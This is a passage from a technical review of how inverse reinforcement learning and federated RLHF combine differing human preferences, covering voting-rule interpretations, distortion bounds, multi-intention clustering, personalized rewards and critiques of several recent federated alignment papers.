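Harsanyi's argument assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. If they don't, adding up rewards can overrule a unanimous wish.

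Suppose a robot serves two operators and can try a side door. Trying it reduces each operator's reward by 0.1. If the door is open, the robot passes through a ward, which is worth 1 to the first operator and −1 to the second. If the door is locked, the robot returns to its dock, which is worth −1 to the first and 1 to the second. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The first operator is 90% sure that the door is open, and the second is 90% sure that it is locked. Each expects a net reward of 0.7, so both want the robot to try the door. But their rewards sum to −0.2 whether the door is open or locked, so a robot that maximises the sum will not try the door.

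The robot isn't obviously wrong. The operators agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. A designer who wants to respect their agreement anyway can't give the operators fixed weights. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that a policy that serves people with different beliefs as well as possible, judged by each person's own beliefs, generally has to give more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better.

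More basically, an expert's false beliefs can look like preferences in IRL. The methods in the earlier sections assume that each expert knows the dynamics of the client's environment. If an operator avoids a door because they wrongly believe it is usually locked, the fitted reward will penalize using that door.

### Pooling as an election

When clients fit one reward to everyone's data, they in effect combine people's preferences by a voting rule, and the type of data determines which rule. One type is pairwise comparisons, where people see two options and pick one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward fitted to many people's comparisons ranks the options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of winning against the alternatives.

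Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The rest badly need the information. The Borda count favours leaving it out, although including it would give higher average utility.

The two rankings agree if the disagreement adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Noothigattu and colleagues' experts generally don't meet this condition, even though they are like-minded, because noise in the weights affects some actions more than others.

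Demonstrations lead to a different voting rule. If experts choose among several actions in one state and each action has its own reward, the jointly fitted reward ranks actions by how often people choose them, much like a plurality vote. An example by Shirali and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Three equally common types of people give the following rewards to summaries of different lengths:

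| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

In pairwise comparisons, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the Borda count ranks it first, although it has the lowest average reward. If the same people chose among all three lengths at once, the medium one would get only 22% of the choices and the others 39% each, so pooled IRL would rank it last, which matches its average reward. In Noothigattu and colleagues' three-action problem, however, the compromise has the highest average reward and can still be the least popular choice.

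The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, estimated each group's rewards from its answers, and calculated whether the Borda ranking could change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others. It could for 20% of the questions.

No method can always recover the average-reward ranking from comparisons that do not record who made them, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, and Shirali and colleagues prove it under a more general model of choice. A federated client that knows whose recordings it holds can avoid the problem by fitting that expert's reward and sending it to be averaged, although the problem of scale remains. This does not work if the client's own records mix many people, as a hospital's do when they don't identify the doctor.

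### How much does a single policy lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from learning with comparisons. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

with the same β for everyone. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

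$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The distortion is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. A distortion of 2.5 means that the method may achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. The distortion is worse when people choose more consistently, because their choices show which option they prefer but give less information about how strongly they prefer it.

When β is large, fitting one reward to the comparisons and then maximising it has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, roughly twice the minimum possible. The minimum is achieved by a rule called *maximal lotteries*, which picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery over the options would win more than half of the comparisons against it.

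This rule would still choose Y for the ten clients, since Y wins 62% of the comparisons. X wins only if each client fits its own reward and then casts one vote, regardless of how consistently its expert behaved. Voting this way requires no common scale, but it discards all information about strength of preference.

Majority voting can also fail to produce a consistent ranking when there are more than two options. If three clients rank the options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, any method that always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either let one voter dictate the result or let the order of two options depend on how voters rank a third.

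IRL clients also have no obvious thing to vote on. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{100}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, too many to rank. If the clients voted separately in each state, the combined policy could send a robot towards the lift at one junction and back again at the next. They could instead vote on a shortlist, perhaps of the policies they learned separately, but the outcome might then depend on who chose the shortlist.

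People may also try to influence the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward voters who misreport their preferences, and averaging rewards has a similar weakness. If the six clients who prefer X had demonstrated it 88% of the time instead of 60%, the averaged reward would have favoured X. An operator who understands the method therefore has a reason to demonstrate their preferred option more often than they usually would.

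### Sorting the demonstrations into groups

If different clients can have different policies, one alternative is to learn several rewards. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, did this for trajectories without labels, using a method called expectation-maximisation. It begins with a guess at $K$ rewards and repeats two steps:

1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that each reward produced it.
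2. Refit each reward to all the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities.

This would suit federated training because each client could do the first step locally, and the second step uses a weighted sum of ordinary IRL gradients.

With many recordings from each of the ten clients, sorting the clients into two clusters would recover the two groups. If each client supplied a single choice, the learner would have only the overall 38% share for X, which ten identical clients could also have produced.

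Someone also has to choose $K$. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for another cluster. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns each step of a demonstration, rather than each expert, to one of $K$ rewards, so an expert can change aims partway through. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for multiple intentions can handle only discrete states, which rules out many robots.

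Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens on simulated robots when $K$ is wrong. Ess-InfoGAIL, an existing method, requires $K$ in advance and a few labelled demonstrations. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, first groups trajectories by how similar the movements are, without fixing the number of groups, and then learns a reward for each group. The scores below measure how well the groups match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

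| Robot | True number of groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct $K$ on every robot. But grouping the demonstrations correctly did not guarantee accurate rewards. On Hopper, CoMI-IRL grouped them perfectly, yet its learned rewards had an average EPIC distance of at least 0.56 from the true ones. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.71.

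Grouping by behaviour can also separate experts who want the same thing. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it lets a user select a style of movement. For federated clients it could be a serious drawback. Operators with identical aims move differently in different buildings, so the method might well group them by floor plan instead of by aim.

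### Personal rewards with something in common

Clusters assume that everyone in a group has the same reward. A less rigid approach gives each client a personal reward but keeps the rewards close together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, expressed this idea with priors that describe how the experts' goals are related. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler version that requires only one extra term in the usual gradient:

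$$\nabla l_i(\theta_i) - \lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of all the personal weights, and λ sets how strongly each client's weights are pulled toward that average. In a federation, the server could compute $\bar\theta$ and send it to the clients each round. The extra term works like FedProx's penalty, except that each client keeps its own $\theta_i$ at the end.

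For the ten clients, with λ = 0.1 and the likelihood averaged over choices, the six favour X by 0.11 and the four favour Y by 1.68. Each group keeps its own preference, but the gaps are closer together than in the separate fits. The shared mean still favours Y, by 0.60. A very large λ would give all ten clients the joint fit, which favours Y by 0.49.

Gleave and Habryka tested this on a 9 × 9 grid with three reward functions, which rewarded silver, gold, or both. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and only a few for the third, the target it had to learn. With personal rewards, two target demonstrations were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Learning from the target demonstrations alone took at least 50, even in the best run. Training one reward on all the data worked when the target rewarded both metals, but never achieved a positive return when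 the target rewarded only one.

This is good evidence that clients can learn from each other even when some of their aims differ. However, the rewards in this experiment differed only in the values of the two metals, and each demonstration was labeled with the reward it came from. The best λ also depends on how similar the rewards are. Gleave and Habryka tried to extend the idea to neural-network rewards on simulated robots, but the underlying IRL method performed poorly there even with ample data for a single task.

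Other methods divide the reward explicitly. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) combines a common reward for the task with a separate reward for each strategy. This is useful if people pursue the same goal in different ways, but behaviour alone does not determine the split, as with Beliaev and Pedarsani's biases. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared preference model that represents each client's preferences as a short list of numbers. The server collects these lists and groups similar clients, so the lists reveal something about each client's values even though the raw data stay local.

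### One reward or several?

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example of how separate policies can raise average utility. Half of the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Any single policy gives an average utility of ½, whereas giving each half its preferred response raises the average to 1.

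Their method serves groups that may overlap and learns from one comparison per person. With enough data, it meets Gölz and colleagues' bound within every group at once, and it does better in groups whose members mostly share a favourite. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person to train it. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same lottery.

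Separate policies are not always possible, which is one reason to want a single reward. One robot in a shared corridor can't keep both one metre and two metres away from the same person. A system also needs a common policy if it can't tell whom it is serving. Shirali and colleagues add that a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preferences. If the experts differ mostly because of mistakes, a shared reward can average the mistakes out, but personal rewards would preserve them. A single reward also lets clients with few recordings benefit from other clients' data, and it is easier for outsiders to inspect and challenge.

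The main argument against a single reward is that it may describe nobody's aims. If two experts want opposite things, a reward fitted to both can leave the robot indifferent between the two outcomes. Averaging requires weights and a scale that behaviour does not reveal, so the system's designer chooses them, perhaps without noticing. The result can neglect a minority with urgent needs, as in the college example, or let a consistent minority overrule the majority, as with the ten clients. If each client runs its own robot, none has to accept such a compromise. Personal rewards can still draw on other clients' data, and Gleave and Habryka's results suggest that learning each one may take few additional demonstrations.

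The answer can also differ between parts of the reward. Operators may disagree about how fast a robot should drive but agree that it must not block a fire exit. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) addresses a similar situation by adding one shared "common-sense" reward to a different task reward in each environment and learning the shared part from demonstrations of all the tasks. But it assumes the task rewards are already known. Clients whose own aims are unknown would have to infer both parts at once and find another way to decide which of their preferences to impose on everyone.

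## How well does federated learning of human preferences work?

A person can look at two results and say which is better instead of demonstrating a task. Developers commonly use such comparisons to train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Comparisons can be as sensitive as demonstrations, because people ask chatbots about their health, money and families.

The usual model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a reward $r_\theta(x,y)$. A person's probability $p$ of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ follows the formula that Gölz and colleagues use, with rewards in place of utilities and β = 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one comparison is

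$$(1-p)\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^-)\big]$$

In IRL, the term after the minus sign comes from the current policy, so a client has to work on a reinforcement-learning problem to compute it. In preference learning, the term comes from the answer the person rejected, which is already in the data, so there is no bi-level problem. Someone still has to train a policy that produces high-reward answers, but this can wait until the reward is finished.

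Federated averaging is easier to apply to comparisons than to IRL. Learning from comparisons involves no policy that can lag behind the reward and no Q-values for the server to average. If people compare complete answers, the environment's dynamics do not matter, so there are no shaping terms to rule out. The comparisons leave only a constant in each request's reward undetermined, and it never affects the choice between two answers.

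Disagreement between clients causes the same problems in preference learning as in inverse reinforcement learning. The scale of the reward still mixes strength of preference with consistency, and someone has to decide how to combine the preferences of clients who want different things.

### Selectors and clusters

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced two systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), FedBis and FedBiscuit. FedBis replaces the reward with a *selector*, a language model that reads a request and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Each client trains the selector on its own comparisons, showing it every pair in both orders, and the server averages the results. The server then generates answers to a separate set of requests with the main LLM, uses the selector to judge pairs of those answers,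 and trains the LLM on the judgements.

A selector needs less memory to train than a reward model, which has to process the two answers separately. But a selector is not a reward function, so it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors. At regular intervals, each client tests all of them on its own data and reports the losses. The server assigns clients to the selectors that fit them best, while keeping group sizes within one client of each other. Each group then trains its own selector. To choose between two answers, the server takes a vote of the selectors. For the ten clients who disagreed about X and Y, three selectors could favour X by two votes to one, whereas a single selector would favour Y. FedBiscuit still produces one LLM for everybody, so a minority may lose every vote even if it has its own selector.

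Wu and colleagues tested both systems on summarising Reddit posts. They used a public data set in which 53 paid labellers had compared summaries, and treated each labeller as a client. The table shows how often another language model, used as a judge, preferred the LLM's summaries to human ones.

| Selector | Gemma-2B, one selector | Three | Five | LLaMA-2-7B, one selector | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
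| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Before this training, the two LLMs scored 67.3% and 76.8%, so learning from the labellers helped in every case. Clustering helped with only one of the three selector models. Wu and colleagues explain that the labellers had met from time to time to reach a consensus, which would leave few differences for clustering to capture.

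Wu and colleagues ran a second test, on general questions, with 200 simulated clients created by dividing a set of Reddit questions by topic. An answer counted as preferred if it had more likes. The clients therefore differed only in what they asked about, and each preference reflected the likes of many users. Against answers by GPT-4, the best single selector raised Gemma's win rate from 2.4% to 4.6%, while the best clustered version reached 4.1%. On LLaMA-2, which started at 4.8%, the clustered version reached 5.6% and the single selector 5.3%. The standard errors were about 0.3 points, so neither lead is convincing.

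### Personal feedback, shared policy

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives each client $k$ its own reward, $R_k^0 + \lambda H_k$, where $R_k^0$ comes from the task, $H_k$ is the feedback of that client's user, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. Each client improves a policy for its own reward, and the server averages the policies.

Their main theorem covers the average return $J$ over all clients. After $M$ rounds with $N$ clients, the expected shortfall from the best shared policy is at most

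$$\frac{h}{cM}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2cN} + \frac{h}{c}\,\lambda H_{\max}$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, $h$ bounds the curvature, $G$ bounds the gradients, σ measures the gradient noise, and $H_{\max}$ bounds the feedback. The constant $c$ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which Fan and colleagues assume although it is a strong requirement in reinforcement learning.

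Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The last term grows with the weight on human feedback, which is odd because $J$ already includes that feedback as part of the reward. This term may be an artefact of the proof, and it is also large. If each answer is a single step, a policy that was perfect for the task reward but ignored the users would fall short by at most $2\lambda H_{\max}$. The theorem's bound is larger than this whenever $h$ is more than twice $c$.

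The middle term shrinks as more clients join, which is right for random noise but wrong for client drift. Suppose 2,000 clients are split evenly between the two losses from the one-dimensional drift example, with exact gradients and no feedback. With ten local steps per round and the theorem's step size, the average loss settles 0.0042 above its minimum, but the theorem's upper bound on that gap falls to 0.0021. So the theorem cannot be right as stated, at least when clients take several local steps.

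A second result concerns the trade-off between shared and personal performance. Measured by the task reward alone, the shared policy does at least as well as the clients' personal policies do on average, minus

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\sqrt{D_k}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the rewards and $D_k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between client $k$'s policy and the shared one. At γ = 0.99, two returns can differ by at most $200R$, while the factor in front of the average is about $28{,}000R$. The bound therefore tells us something only if the policies are almost identical. Fan and colleagues also show that the loss of shared performance grows at most in proportion to λ. This limits the price of personal feedback without proving that there has to be one.

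In one experiment, ten clients had the film ratings of ten real users, and a set of rules turned those ratings into simulated feedback. Over five rounds, average accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78%. Results varied widely between users, and the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was 0.61 for one user and 0.06 for another. In a second experiment, five clients trained a small language model to write film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the human. In a single run, the federated model earned about as much reward as a centrally trained one.

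### Countries as clients

A server can also collect scores from the clients' reward models without moving the models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in an international opinion survey as a client. The survey has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and the media. An LLM reads a question and predicts how a "typical group" would divide among the answers, or ranks the answers by popularity. Each country's reward model scores the output by how well it matches that country's opinions. The server combines the scores into one reward and trains the LLM on it.

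Four rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ compete. Three of them, the minimum, the average and the maximum, are special cases of a formula that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

This approaches the minimum as α goes to −∞, the average as α goes to 0, and the maximum as α goes to +∞. The fourth rule, which Srewa and colleagues propose, gives each country its own $\alpha_i$ based on its past scores $h_i$:

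$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha_i r_i}\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

Suppose two countries have averaged 0.9 and 0.7 so far, which gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. One prediction would score 0.9 with the first country and 0.5 with the second, and another would score 0.65 with both. The first prediction has the higher average and maximum, and the second has the higher minimum. The adaptive rule also ranks the second prediction higher, because it gives more weight to the second country, whose past scores are lower. If both countries had the same average so far, the rule would rank the first prediction higher. With many countries, each $\alpha_i r_i$ is usually small, so the formula is close to a weighted average.

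Two of the rewards have the wrong sign as printed. The Wasserstein reward is the distance between the predicted and actual opinions, divided by one less than the number of options, so it is 0 for a perfect match and rises as the prediction gets worse. The Kullback–Leibler reward has the same fault. An LLM that maximised either would learn to predict every country's opinions badly. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.10 to about 0.05 during training, so the software presumably reversed the sign somewhere. If it did so only after combining the countries' rewards, taking the minimum would select the country whose opinions were predicted best, and the adaptive weights would also favour countries with small distances. It is therefore unclear which rule the experiments with these two rewards tested.

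The adaptive rule may also have had no effect in some tests. It switches to a plain average whenever a fairness index, which is 1 if all countries give the same scores, reaches 0.9. On the Wasserstein and cosine measures, the index was already 0.98 and 0.97 before reinforcement learning began. With the cosine reward, the adaptive rule and the plain average give the same results to two decimals on most measures.

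The ranking task avoids both problems. Its main score gives credit for every answer in the right position, with more credit for higher positions. With four options, getting only the first one right earns 0.4. (The paper calls this a Borda score, but it is not the Borda count used in voting.)

| Rule | Average country | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
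| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score across countries, but plain averaging did best for the worst-served country, even though the adaptive rule is meant to help countries that fall behind. Srewa and colleagues give 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score in their text, but their table lists 0.61 as its average score.

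### A gain of up to 28%

The same researchers revised the method a few months later in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026). They define the Wasserstein reward as 1 minus the distance, which corrects the sign, and replace the Kullback–Leibler reward with a bounded one that also has the right sign. They raise the threshold for switching to a plain average from 0.9 to 0.99 and base the weights on a moving average of past scores. They also add a survey of demographic groups within the United States and test three LLMs with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

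According to the abstract, APPA improves alignment for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. The 28% comes from one case, in which Gemma ranked answers to the international survey. The table gives the worst-served group's score in all six ranking tests. "Fine-tuned" refers to the model trained only to give the most common answer, which was the starting point for the three rules.

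| Survey and LLM | Original LLM | Fine-tuned | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.285 |
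| US groups, Qwen | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

APPA beat averaging by 17% to 28% on the international survey and by 2% to 10% on the US survey. In the 28% case, the worst-served country did worse with averaging than with the original LLM, and APPA's gain over the original LLM was 6%. For two of the three LLMs on the US survey, the worst-served group would have done slightly better if training had stopped before reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

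When the LLMs predicted the full spread of opinion in each country, APPA beat averaging for the worst-served country by about 4% on Gemma and Llama and by 15% on Qwen.

APPA usually beats the minimum rule even for the worst-served country. The minimum rule judges each answer separately, by how it rates with the country that is unhappiest with it. That may not be the country with the lowest overall score, which APPA's weights favour.

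The fairness index is also computed question by question and can be misleading. On the international survey, the fine-tuned Gemma had an index of 0.940 and a gap of only 0.007 between the average score and the worst-served country's score. APPA raised the index to 0.999, but the gap grew to 0.018. Both scores rose, so the wider gap isn't necessarily bad.

### One starting point, many rewards

All the methods so far produce one model for everybody. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead train a shared reward model that each client then adjusts to its own comparisons.

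The first experiment used 40 artificial clients in four equal groups. Each group preferred either elementary or PhD-level explanations, and either humorous or serious ones. Federated averaging gave a reward model that was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. After ten steps of local training, its accuracy was 93.5%. A model trained centrally on all the data reached 52.2% after the same ten steps, and separate models for the four true groups reached 91.5%.

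This happens because clients with opposite tastes still need models that recognise the same features. Someone who likes jokes and someone who dislikes them both need a model that can recognise jokes. Averaging preserves this shared ability while the opposite preferences cancel out, so the averaged model can tell the answers apart but hardly favours either. A few training steps are then enough to make it favour one.

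The cancellation fails if one group is larger. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the shared model leaned heavily towards the majority after 200 rounds. On comparisons it got wrong, it favoured the wrong answer by an average of 27 units of reward, compared with 2.3 in the balanced case. Ten local steps did not correct this, and accuracy stayed at 62%. The remedy, FedGD, first groups clients by which of several trial models fits them best, then trains a new shared model, drawing clients equally from each group. After ten steps, its accuracy was 92.4%.

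Ordinary federated averaging works nearly as well as FedGD when trained for longer. With 400 rounds, it reached 90.6% after ten local steps and 93.8% after 80, the latter matching FedGD. In an earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, FedGD's first author, Kim (2026), also concluded that one shared starting point is enough if clients can do sufficient local training.

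The more important test used 34 of the real labellers from the Reddit data. The table gives accuracy on their held-out comparisons after 240 steps of personal training.

| Reward model | Own data only | Pooled start | Federated averaging | FedGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 54.6% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 67.7% | 66.4% | 71.5% | 72.4% |

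Joining clearly helped clients, who scored 4 to 8 points higher with ordinary federated averaging than when training alone. Many federated IRL experiments lack this baseline. FedGD's further gain is less certain, because it amounts to 15 to 30 of the 1,700 test comparisons and the main results come from a single random seed.

The same idea might suit IRL with neural-network rewards, since operators who disagree about how close to drive to people all need a reward function that can detect people. But each local step would require an up-to-date policy, so personalised training would take much more computation.

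### A short description of each client

Koo and colleagues avoid separate training for each client by feeding the client's 32-entry vector $z$ into a shared selector. A network infers a probability distribution over $z$ from the client's comparisons. With little data, the network tends to return the same default distribution for every client. To prevent this, each client uses a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions as its default and learns which ones resemble its own. Training also pulls the vectors of each group of similar clients towards a different point.

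The data came from a public set of conversations. Half the clients had only comparisons of answers by helpfulness, and the other half had only comparisons by harmlessness. With ten clients and a Qwen model, GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than an untrained model's 66% of the time for helpfulness and 89% for harmlessness, compared with 49% and 75% for FedBiscuit. With 100 clients, each with less data, the scores fell to 55% and 82%, compared with 42% and 69% for FedBiscuit. The method also worked for clients that had not taken part in training, scoring only 2 to 3 points lower.

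The published formula makes these results hard to interpret. It adds a correction that depends only on $z$ to the selector's scores for "A" and "B". If $z$ is fixed for a client, the correction is the same for every pair of answers, so it can shift the selector toward the first position but not toward helpful answers. The selector can adapt to a client's values only if $z$ changes from pair to pair, or if the software does something the formula leaves out.

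The test conditions also favoured the method. There were two kinds of client, and Koo and colleagues set the number of groups to two. Real people usually care about both helpfulness and harm and differ in how they balance them.

### Asking the right client

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a server to answer questions about images, using reward models that stay with the clients. Each client first trains its own reward model. The clients then jointly train a *router*, a small network that predicts whose data a question and answer resemble. During the server's training, each answer goes to the client the router picks, and that client returns a score, rescaled to a mean and spread common to all clients. The method doesn't average the reward models, so they can have completely different designs.

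Three clients held different questions from one multiple-choice benchmark. One had questions about diagrams, another about books, maps and posters, and the third about the positions of objects. The original model answered 76.4% correctly. Routing raised this to 80.0%, and every other method lowered it. Parameter averaging gave 69.7%, averaging the clients' scores gave 62.7%, and the adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues gave 53.3%. Routing without the rescaling gave only 62.1%.

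The router keeps learning during training, and without this its accuracy was 68.4%. The printed formula here also has the wrong sign. The router favors high values, but the formula gives it a 1 when its last choice failed to improve the training objective and a 0 when that choice succeeded.

The adaptive rule did slightly better than routing when the training questions came from a different source than any client's data, though it had to query every client about every answer.

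In this experiment, a "preferred" answer was a correct one, and the clients were experts on different subjects with no conflicting values. If two clients disagreed about a question, the router would pick the one whose past data looked more similar to the question, which is a poor reason to let that client decide.

### Do these clients stand in for people?

The survey experiments come closest to measuring values, but the LLM's task is to predict opinions. One survey question is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. A country's answers show what its people think about Germany, but little about how they would want a chatbot to discuss it. The LLM also has to rank "don't know" along with the other options.

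Treating a country as one client also hides the disagreement inside it. In the ranking task, a country's preferred answer is the one most of its respondents gave, even if nearly half chose another. Countries answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues use a separate model's predictions, rather than the survey answers, as the targets for every question. A country can therefore appear badly served because that model predicts its opinions poorly.

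The Reddit labellers are better stand-ins for separate users, since each of them made the choices attributed to them. However, they were judging summaries under common instructions, which is very different from disagreeing about what matters. The simulated clients do disagree, but their tastes are opposed by design and fall into neat groups, which favours methods that look for groups.

None of these papers describes a system in live use, with people or organisations that keep their own data. Clients in such a system might misreport, as they might with averaged rewards. Under the adaptive rule, two countries with past scores of 0.8 have equal weight, but if one subtracts 0.2 from every score it reports, its weight rises to 88%. The server cannot check the scores because it never sees the data behind them.
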